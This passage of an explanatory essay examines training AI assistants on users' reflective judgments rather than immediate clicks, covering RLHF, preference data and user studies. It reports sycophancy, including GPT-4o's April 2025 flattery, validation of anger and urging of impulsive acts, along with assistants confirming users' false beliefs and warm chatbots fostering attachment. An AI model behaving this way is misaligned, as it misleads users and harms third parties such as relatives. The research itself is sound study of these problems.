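# Training AI assistants on reflective preferences instead of immediate choices

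## How assistants learn from users' choices, and what a reflective preference is

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. In a later stage called post-training, its developer trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and behave in ways that people find useful. This stage relies partly on human judgments of the model's responses. People usually judge a response right after reading it, before they have used it.

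Training on reflective preferences would use what users endorse after thinking about a response or seeing what it led to, instead of their immediate choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, observes that most datasets of human preferences capture short-term preferences, so a model trained on them may fail to serve its users' long-term interests. The case for training on reflective preferences starts from this observation.

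A user who has quarrelled with a sister might ask an assistant to help write an angry message, like the draft, send it, and regret it a few days later. The message also hurts the sister, who took no part in the conversation with the assistant. Sharma and colleagues found similar real cases, in which users sent messages the assistant had drafted and later expressed regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Such cases are rare, and the severe forms of the problems the researchers looked for appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

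### From two drafts to a trained assistant

The best-known way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, follows the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. The developer first trains the language model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it replies to a prompt instead of merely continuing it. Then the developer collects preferences by having the model write two responses to the same prompt and asking a person, either a paid rater or an ordinary user, to pick the better one. Suppose that draft A of the message to the sister is cutting, draft B makes the same complaint without the insults, and the user, still furious, picks A.

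One pick carries little information. From a great many of them the developer fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this is typically a small network on top of an existing language model. A higher reward means that people are more likely to prefer the response. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

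$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r(x, A)* is the reward for draft A, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. If draft A gets a reward of 1.5 and draft B gets 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 would be expected to pick A. Equal rewards would give 50 in 100, and a gap of 2 would give about 88. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73. Partly for this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

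To fit the model, the developer starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the model's parameters to make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person picked. With a gap of 1 in A's favor, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a choice the model gave a low probability changes the parameters more. If 73 of 100 users chose draft A over draft B, a gap of about 1 fits best. The fitted gap is the only information kept from the hundred choices, and it doesn't include why anyone chose A, how angry they were at the time, or what happened after they pressed send.

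In the last step, the language model, which engineers now call the policy, writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The developer also keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, because optimizing hard against an imperfect score tends to produce bad responses that score well. Even so, the process can make the policy favor the majority's choice more consistently than users do. Users split 73 to 27 over the two drafts, but the reward model always scores the cutting one higher.

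Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that updates the policy straight from the pairs of responses. This method uses the same clicks, made at the same moment, so any flaws in them affect it too.

### Thumbs, return visits and written rules

A thumbs-up gives less information about a user's preferences than a choice between drafts, because the user rates a single response up or down without seeing an alternative. A user who approves the cutting draft may not know that a calmer one was available.

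In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal, and within days it began to withdraw the update. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it gave users unjustified agreement or praise because this pleased them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the shift to a combination of changes and said the thumbs signal was a likely contributor. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

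Return visits are an even cruder signal, because they reflect the product as a whole and cannot be traced to one particular response. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. But people also return out of habit or loneliness. OpenAI also looks at usage patterns when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users. In this kind of trial, return visits do not train the model response by response, but they can influence which model is released to the public.

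Current assistants are also trained for things other than pleasing users. Sharma and colleagues note that post-training now often includes synthetic data, which a model writes based on a specification or constitution (a document that sets out how the assistant should behave). Human feedback still has a central role. OpenAI says its reward signals include correctness, safety, agreement with its own specification, and whether users like the response.

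Some preference pairs need no human judge. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his book, Lambert describes a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in lower-case letters. The developer samples one response with that instruction and one without it, and a short program labels the one that follows the instruction as preferred. No such program can check whether a message to a sister was a good idea. For personal matters like that, the developer can use its written rules and people's reactions, and it matters when people react.

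### Revealed, stated and second-order preferences

When a user picks draft A to send and a developer treats that click as evidence of what the user wants, the developer is relying on a revealed preference, one inferred from what a person does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects this practice to rational choice theory in economics. The theory assumes that people act to satisfy their preferences, so an observer can infer those preferences from their choices. A stated preference is what a person says when asked to compare options, as when a paid rater answers the question "which response is better?" The Bradley–Terry formula treats revealed and stated preferences the same way.

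Economists have long questioned whether choices show what people want. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Lambert cites both against compressing what people want into one score, and adds that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed. Reflective judgments may also drift and depend on framing.

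The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of preferences about preferences in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). First-order desires are desires to do or not to do something, such as smoking. A person has a second-order desire when they want to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. In Frankfurt's view, many animals have first-order desires, but only humans appear able to evaluate their own desires.

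Frankfurt then draws a distinction that matters for training, between wanting to have a desire and wanting that desire to determine what one does. A physician who treats drug addicts wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but he doesn't want to act on it and may prudently put the drug out of his own reach. Another man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that actually moves him. Frankfurt calls this man's attitude a second-order volition. His unwilling addict has one too, because he wants his desire to abstain to guide what he does, but he takes the drug anyway.

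The preference a user might report to a developer about flattery is usually a volition in this sense. The user enjoys flattery but does not want that enjoyment to decide how the assistant talks. The user with the sister might say, on a calm day, "When I'm angry I want to hurt people, and I don't want help with that." A reward model fitted to clicks would capture what the user wanted while angry but not their objection to getting help with it.

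A second-order preference is best treated as good evidence about what a user wants, but other evidence can outweigh it. Teaching notes from Pomona College raise the questions of whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants, and why the analysis should stop there when third- and fourth-order desires are also possible. Someone brought up never to complain may be ashamed of justified anger, and for that person sending the blunt message might be the freer act. Frankfurt himself accepts that people can be mistaken about their own desires.

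### What each signal would record about the message

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks what an AI agent should do if the person it serves lacks important information, reasons badly, or tries to involve it in harming themselves or others. Time can help with missing information and bad reasoning, but it is much less clear whether it helps with harm to others.

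Three signals could supply some of what a click lacks, and they differ in when they are collected and what the user knows by then. A developer can ask for second-order preferences at any time, even before the first conversation, when the user knows something about their own weaknesses but not how a given message will turn out. A hindsight rating is the user's judgment of one past interaction after seeing its results, real or simulated. A delayed reward is a training signal that the developer computes from something measured hours, days or weeks later. The user may not give a judgment or know that anything is being measured. Whether a delayed reward is reflective depends on what the developer chooses to measure and not on the delay alone, since even a return visit a week later would qualify as one.

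| Signal | When it arises | What it would record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | While the user reads the draft | The cutting draft wins, or gets a thumbs-up | The user's later regret; the sister's hurt, unless the user has it in mind |
| Second-order preference | On any calm day, perhaps weeks earlier | "Don't help me act on my anger" | The facts of this quarrel, including whether the anger was fair; the sister's own view |
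| Hindsight rating | After the sister has replied | A low rating for the cutting draft | Any hurt that the sister hides or that the user does not mind |
| Delayed reward | Two weeks later, say | Whatever the developer measures: a return visit, or an answer to "are you two speaking?" | Everything else, including the sister's side unless someone asks her |

The sister is missing from every row, wholly or in part. She is a third party, someone affected by the interaction who is neither the user nor the developer. An externality is a harm or benefit to third parties that the user's own rating does not fully count. Users are rarely indifferent to everyone else, so their ratings often reflect some of these effects. A user who loves the sister feels some of her hurt, and also loses something if she stops answering the phone. Only the hurt that the rating leaves out is an externality. Externalities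 can also be benefits. For example, a harsh message might push the sister to see a doctor about her drinking, while the user remembers only the argument and gives the draft a lower rating.

Suppose instead that the message works. The sister gives way on whatever the quarrel was about because she dreads another message like it, and the user is delighted. The hindsight rating goes up because the user has had time to think and likes how things turned out, but the sister is worse off than before. Reflection has improved the user's judgment of their own interests without doing anything for hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list anti-social preferences among the known difficulties of aligning AI with people's preferences. Gabriel argues that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, since people can be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe. The same problem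 applies to choices people have considered carefully.

Before rebuilding its training around reflective judgments, a developer would need to know three things. The first is whether these judgments are more stable than immediate ones, since a user who regrets the message on Thursday might stand by it again on Sunday. The second is whether they are any fairer to people like the sister. The third is whether anyone can collect enough of them, since users take days to regret a choice they made with a click.

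## Checking whether immediate approval differs from later judgment

Reflective judgments are harder to collect than clicks, so a developer should first find out where the two differ. The most direct check is to ask the same users to rate the same responses twice, once immediately and again after they have experienced the results. One user study, described in a later section, came close to this by showing people simulated results. Most researchers have used less direct evidence, such as signs of regret in chat logs, people's well-being weeks after a conversation, and changes in ratings over a month of daily use.

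### Ratings of conversations that could lead users astray

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is the largest of these checks. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation disempowers the user in one of these ways. A doctor has this potential over a patient because the doctor controls prescriptions and explains the illness, but a good doctor doesn't harm the patient.

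The potential takes three forms. Claude might confirm a user's belief in a government plot (reality distortion), judge whether the user is a good person (value judgment distortion), or make value-laden decisions for the user, such as what to text a partner (action distortion). Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, graded the potential in the rest from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

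Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about one in 1,300, all from one week in December 2025. The other two forms were rarer. Even so, the researchers estimate that an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day would have severe reality distortion potential in about 76,000 of them.

The researchers checked whether users approve of such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, interactions with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall baseline. This doesn't prove that users liked the worrying part, because the ratings covered whole conversations and came only from people who chose to rate. They also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful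 answer.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, and here the ratings split:

- Interactions in which users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted had ratings well below the baseline.
- Other users adopted false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Interactions of this kind had ratings above the baseline, and most of these users expressed continued belief and no regret.

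Part of this contrast comes from the sorting, because the classifier often recognized a bad action by the user's regret. But the cases also differ in the feedback users get. A user who sends a bad message can learn from what happens next, for example if their sister stops answering. A user who now believes that relatives are spying on them may never encounter anything they would accept as a correction. If a developer asked this user for a new rating a month later, they would probably give another thumbs-up. Hindsight ratings can therefore catch a bad message much more easily than a false belief, even though false beliefs were more common. Signs of them appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, compared with 0.018% for distorted actions.

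Both figures are probably too low. The classifier could only find regret that users expressed in the same conversation, and many people who regret a message don't go back to tell the assistant. Those who did go back had already seen what the message led to, so a thumbs-down from them may well have been a hindsight rating, even though it came through the ordinary feedback button.

### What a standard preference model does with these responses

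Developers don't usually train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 3,600 candidate conversations with Claude's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses for each conversation.

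They then used best-of-N sampling, drawing N responses and keeping the one the preference model scored highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high-scoring responses, so it gives a rough preview of training against that model. The share of disempowering answers among the winners barely changed as N grew, even though the 32 responses often included better alternatives. The share would have risen if the model rewarded disempowering answers and fallen if it penalized them.

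So this preference model neither encouraged disempowerment, as the raw thumbs ratings seemed to, nor discouraged it. The prompts were artificial, and the grader was noisy, sometimes passing a response only because Claude had added a phrase like "but you know best" to otherwise unchanged advice.

The high ratings may instead reflect a desire to defer that lasts after reflection, a possibility the researchers take seriously. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may want Claude to write them all, and may still want this after a month of thought. In that case the thumbs-up and the reflective judgment agree, so there is nothing to correct. The thumbs data can't distinguish these users from those who would change their minds, because nobody asked them again.

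None of these ratings came from the people the conversations were about. Yet reality distortion most often concerned what somebody else was thinking, and value judgment distortion most often concerned somebody else's character or conduct, with Claude calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". The initial screening also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so the study leaves out many users who set out to hurt someone. Responses that users approve of may harm third parties even when the user means well. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict.

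### Following advice for weeks without feeling better

Chat logs don't record what happens after a conversation ends, so the randomized trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) followed up with participants. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned for the follow-up two to three weeks later.

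By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received some suggestions. But the people who had discussed a problem were no better off on a well-being score that combined ten questionnaires. Right after the conversation, they scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

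A developer who counted advice taken as a sign of success would have been pleased with GPT-4o. The trial doesn't show that people came to judge the advice more harshly over time. When the researchers asked at the follow-up, weeks later, whether the advice had made people feel better, those who had followed it gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The same was true of people who had followed advice about hobbies. People's favorable view of the advice, even weeks later, didn't match how their well-being compared with that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

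Well-being is also an imperfect test of advice. A user may apologize to a sister because it is the right thing to do and feel no happier three weeks later. The trial had no group without a chatbot, relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

People did not become more selective about following advice as the stakes rose. More than 60% followed advice that a model had graded as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which GPT-4o flattered them more, although an overall measure of sycophancy had no clear relation to following it. A user's willingness to act on a response is therefore weak evidence that the response is good, even when a mistake would matter most.

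### Ratings that change with repeated use

Post-training usually relies on reactions to single conversations, while many people talk to an assistant every day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied repeated use by asking 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of the open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking", using a steering vector, which is a pattern added to the model's internal activity at an adjustable strength. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user.

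After the first conversation, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. The warm versions also improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more on average, but this benefit faded too. After a month, the researchers found no difference in emotional or social health between people who had used warm and cold versions.

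First impressions thus exaggerated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. The warm versions were still slightly ahead at the end of the month, so the order was right. But participants gave those final ratings right after a conversation, so they were immediate judgments too. Nobody asked participants to look back over the four weeks and say which kind of assistant they would have wanted.

Meanwhile, attachment went up. People who had used the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points on average) and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship (also about 6 points). A developer who judged the versions by how many users came back, instead of by ratings, would probably have chosen a warm version too. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", and it is a reason to be careful with any delayed reward based on return visits.

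Ratings can rise with repeated use. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, the participant's answers to a long survey, or no personal information. In all three groups, people found the chatbot more useful and competent, and felt closer to it, as the days passed. These increases were small, between 0.12 and 0.19 standard deviations per session. People also became more willing to take its advice.

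Personalization made little difference to most outcomes. People with a personalized chatbot did not report clearly more regret about what they had shared or decided than the control group did. The differences were 0.13 standard deviations for the survey version and 0.08 for the memory version. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so it could easily have missed a small rise in regret. Five days is also a short time to come to regret a decision about a relationship, and the study did not measure whether the advice worked.

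In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, helpfulness ratings for conversations about personal matters fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for conversations about politics. Because usefulness rose over five days in one study and relative helpfulness fell over four weeks in another, a developer can't predict later ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from early ones.

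### A model that passed its trial

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer trusting immediate approval and having to undo the result. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

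Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence of a problem. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

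OpenAI believes that its changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs ratings, weakened a primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary signal scores the calm message to the sister 1 point above the cutting one, while the thumbs signal scores the cutting one 2 points above the calm one. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the calm message scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If users' ratings stay the same but their weight rises to 40%, the cutting message scores 0.2 points higher.

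The episode is limited evidence that immediate and later judgment differ. The people who liked the model in the trial may not have been the same people who objected to it after the release, and OpenAI published no figures on how many users changed their minds. The later judgment that decided the outcome was OpenAI's own. The update also combined several changes, and OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the thumbs signal to measure its effect.

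### Do preference data cause sycophancy?

Many researchers have argued that models become sycophantic because people pick flattering answers and preference training teaches models to give them. If that were the main cause, training on better judgments would greatly reduce sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences*) tested the account on three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy by testing whether each copy gave up correct answers when a user pushed back, echoed the user's opinions, and validated people who asked for personal advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four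 of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in most of the others.

The personal advice result is the most relevant here. Scores on that test rose from 41–53% in the raw language models to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning, then hardly changed. By contrast, the raw models abandoned their answers under pushback most often.

These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference data may not resemble the thumbs ratings of a mass-market chatbot, so the study is compatible with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. Preferences could also affect a model earlier in training. OpenAI says its example answers come partly from existing models, and a new model could learn flattery by imitating an older one that learned it from ratings. Still, Yang and colleagues show that the usual explanation needs evidence its supporters have rarely provided.

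*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, examines three collections of human choices. To separate sycophancy from justified agreement, the researchers used a grader that judges both how far a response agrees with the user's claim and whether the claim deserves it. HH-RLHF contains choices by paid workers playing the part of a user, Chatbot Arena contains votes from real users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

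The table shows the gap for each collection in percentage points. The gap is how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

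The overall preference for agreement is weak, and the most common result in every collection was a tie. Much of the preference is also harmless, because people preferred agreement with true claims. The exception is at the bottom of the moral scale in Chatbot Arena, where users made unjustified claims about right and wrong or about another person. The more agreeable response to these claims won far more often than it lost. A user's claim that a sister deserved to be humiliated would be an example.

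The annotators for Community Alignment, who also judged without having seen any results, slightly preferred less agreement with such claims. The collections differ in their examples, instructions and annotators, so the cause is uncertain. But a developer may be able to remove some of the pressure toward flattery by changing who judges and what they are asked, without waiting for anyone to reflect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend rebalancing the data so that the reward for agreement isn't concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting.

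Sycophancy also has sources that better ratings would not address. In the same study, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Training a small model against an automated judge told to emphasize values like empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, compared with training against a judge told to play those values down.

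Together, the two papers weaken the claim that ordinary preference training creates sycophancy. They don't undermine the more modest claim that this training often fails to remove it, which also fits the best-of-N test on Claude's preference model. Reflective judgments could help remove it, but a developer who changed only the preference data would leave much of the problem in place.

### Which tasks need a later judgment

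Later judgments are most worth collecting for personal advice, especially about messages and decisions that involve other people. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. Users also act on these subjects outside the chat and learn from the results. Later judgments of the assistant's warmth are worth collecting too, since its appeal fades with use, but a developer would have to ask people what they think of their habit of talking to the assistant, not just whether they enjoyed today's conversation.

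Ratings are harder to check when they concern users' beliefs about themselves or other people's motives. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are clearly unreliable when an assistant has confirmed a delusion, but asking the same users again later may not help, because they may still believe it. A developer needs some outside check on the facts.

Immediate approval seems adequate when users can test the response on the spot. Someone who asks for a shorter paragraph or a formula that adds up a column can see at once whether they got it. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations, and less than 1% of those showed disempowerment potential. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of how helpful a chatbot was were also much steadier than ratings of how engaging it was. Warm and cold versions scored about the same on helpfulness at the start and end of the month. These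 findings don't show that users judge code well. A program can run perfectly today and still contain a security flaw that nobody notices for a year, and the flaw may harm the program's customers rather than the person who gave it a thumbs-up.

The gap between first and later ratings can vary by person as well as by task. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Many of the writers found the model's praise irritating, and some pitched it deliberately bad business ideas to see whether it would object. These users may already mark flattery down in their immediate ratings. Others, often people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirmation and valued it. People who post about flattery on Reddit are not typical users,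 but a developer who averaged ratings across both groups could find no gap even if individuals had large gaps in opposite directions. It would be safer to compare each person's first and later ratings, starting with a sample of conversations about relationships and health and a smaller sample of everything else.

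## Asking users which of their preferences they endorse

Thumbs-up ratings can't distinguish users who would endorse their reliance on an assistant from those who would come to regret it. Asking users might reveal the difference, but a blunt question such as "Do you endorse your liking for flattery?" invites an obvious answer, and most people have never worked out how they want an assistant to treat them when they are angry or lonely. Researchers have therefore built interviews in which people judge concrete cases and explain their judgments.

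### From a judgment to a stored preference

The interviews differ in detail, but a developer could combine them into one procedure with six steps. For the user who quarrelled with a sister, it might go like this on a calm evening:

1. Show the user examples of behavior. Here they are three replies to a request for an angry message: the cutting draft, the calm draft, and a suggestion to wait until morning.
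2. Ask for a judgment. "When you're this angry, which of these do you want from the assistant?" The user picks the calm draft.
3. Ask for the reason. The user answers, "When I'm angry I want to hurt people, and I don't want help with that."
4. Present a case that conflicts with the reason. "Your landlord has ignored six emails about a broken boiler. You're furious and ask for a harsh message. Should the assistant still tone it down?"
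5. Let the user revise. "No, he's earned it. I meant people I love."
6. Store the result in a form that the assistant or its training can use.

The landlord case shows that the user's stated reason was broader than what they meant. Without the revision, the assistant would have softened the message to the landlord against the user's considered wishes. But reflection can make a preference less generous as well as more accurate, because the revision also removes whatever protection the first answer gave the landlord, who is as much a third party as the sister.

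The developer can store the user's answer as a rule, as text or as a weight. A rule such as "never write insults to family members" is easy to inspect, but it fails in cases nobody foresaw, such as a rude birthday toast for a brother who would love it. Text preserves the user's own explanation, which a language model can apply to new cases, but the outcome then depends on how the model interprets it.

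A weight changes the reward to reflect a preference the user endorses. Suppose a reward model fitted to clicks gives the cutting draft 1.5 points and the calm draft 0.5. If the developer subtracts 1.5 points for insults aimed at loved ones, the cutting draft falls to 0 and the calm one scores higher. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a blog post on how an AI could infer what people want, describes a similar correction. It starts from a person's revealed preferences and adds a bias term that depends only on their higher-order preferences, so anger counts as a bias only if the person disowns it. A weight lets the developer balance an endorsed preference against other considerations, but nobody can tell from the number 1.5 why the user wanted the penalty.

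Small changes in wording can change what the interview measures:

| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| "Do you like the cutting draft?" | A first-order preference at that moment |
| "Do you wish you didn't want to hurt people when you're angry?" | A wish about having the desire |
| "When you're angry and ask for a cutting message, what should the assistant do?" | A second-order volition, meaning which desire the user wants to act on |
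| "Will you be glad next week that you sent it?" | A forecast, which events can prove wrong |
| "Should assistants help people send cruel messages?" | An opinion about everyone, which the user may not apply to themselves |
| "Do you want help being a kinder person?" | Mostly a willingness to agree with something that sounds good |

The most useful question for training is what the assistant should do, because the answer is an instruction. Asking users whether they want to have a desire is not enough, since a user may be content to feel vengeful but not want help with revenge.

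The interviewer's adjectives can also affect the answer, since users are more likely to reject a draft called "cruel" than the same draft called "honest". It is safer to show the draft itself and make both answers sound respectable: "Some people want an assistant to write exactly what they ask for when they're angry. Others want it to slow them down. Which is closer to what you want?" This wording still doesn't mention the sister. The interviewer could add "Think about how she will feel when she reads it", but then the developer is influencing whose interests the user considers.

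### A dialogue that becomes a reward model

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) turned much of this procedure into a working system, but they didn't test it on an AI assistant. In the first of their two studies, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. Participants judged whether the agent they were watching behaved respectfully.

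The system clusters many recordings of the agent and shows the user a typical one from each cluster, so that the user sees varied behavior. The user explains in a few sentences whether the agent was respectful. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others. For example, if the user seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, the system might ask whether picking up garbage or stealing apples also matters. The user says whether the guess is right, responds to the suggestions, and can explain the first recordings again.

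Next, the system asks about the recording whose label is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty from the probabilities that the language model gives to the two labels:

$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{respectful}} - p_{\text{disrespectful}}|$$

If a recording's two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, and the user's explanation would be valuable. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, the uncertainty is 0.02, and asking would waste the user's time.

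Finally, the whole conversation goes into the prompt of a language model, which labels descriptions of new behavior as respectful or disrespectful. Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model. It needs no separate training because the user's words in the prompt specify what to reward. For the user with the sister, the prompt would contain the exchange about the landlord and "people I love", and the model would use it to score new drafts.

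After the dialogue, participants labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of them for testing. The reflective system reached an accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the dialogue. Accuracy here weights both labels equally, so guessing scores 50%. In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should swerve in accidents where someone would be hurt either way. The reflective system's accuracy was 65%, compared with 53% without the dialogue. The gains of 9 and 12 percentage points are encouraging, but the second is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points.

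An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), makes the cause of these gains less certain. It reports the same two studies, so it adds no independent evidence, but it describes the comparison in more detail. The non-reflective version received only what participants had written before they began to reflect. The reflective version therefore had more text to work from, which may explain part of its lead. Participants also labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so if the dialogue had changed someone's idea of respect, the non-reflective version had to predict their new judgments from their old explanations.

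In the first study, seven of the 21 participants revised their explanations, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed how they defined respect. The suggestions may have drawn out views they already held or given them new ones. In the second study, only one of the nine participants revised their explanations, yet accuracy still rose. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences even when it doesn't change them.

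The dialogue was most useful where people disagreed. The 21 participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used exactly the same set. With four explained examples per person, the reflective system did better than separate small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person, which reached 59%. A single network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. In the car study, where people agreed more, the individual networks reached 79% and the shared one 77%, compared with 65% for the reflective system. Labelling all 50 car scenarios was also faster, taking participants about 12 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the dialogue.

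A developer could therefore save long interviews for subjects on which users differ and have reasons that their choices don't show. Family quarrels seem to be one such subject, but Blair and colleagues tested only grids and cars. They also did not train any agent with the resulting reward models.

### Judging which value is wiser

A personal reward model can account for one user's exception for landlords, but an assistant also needs defaults for users who have never been interviewed. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose building these defaults from many people's values and their judgments of which values are wiser.

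They use "value" to mean something a person looks for when choosing and cares about beyond the practical needs of that choice. For example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might look for a place intimate enough for a real conversation, which is a value. The restaurant also has to be open, but that is only a practical need.

A GPT-4 chatbot tries to find people's values by asking what they pay attention to when they make a certain kind of choice. If a participant gives a slogan, the chatbot can ask what good thing the slogan is meant to protect. It can also ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. The answers become a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person attends to. In a trial with 500 Americans, 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who began with statements like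 "Abortion is murder".

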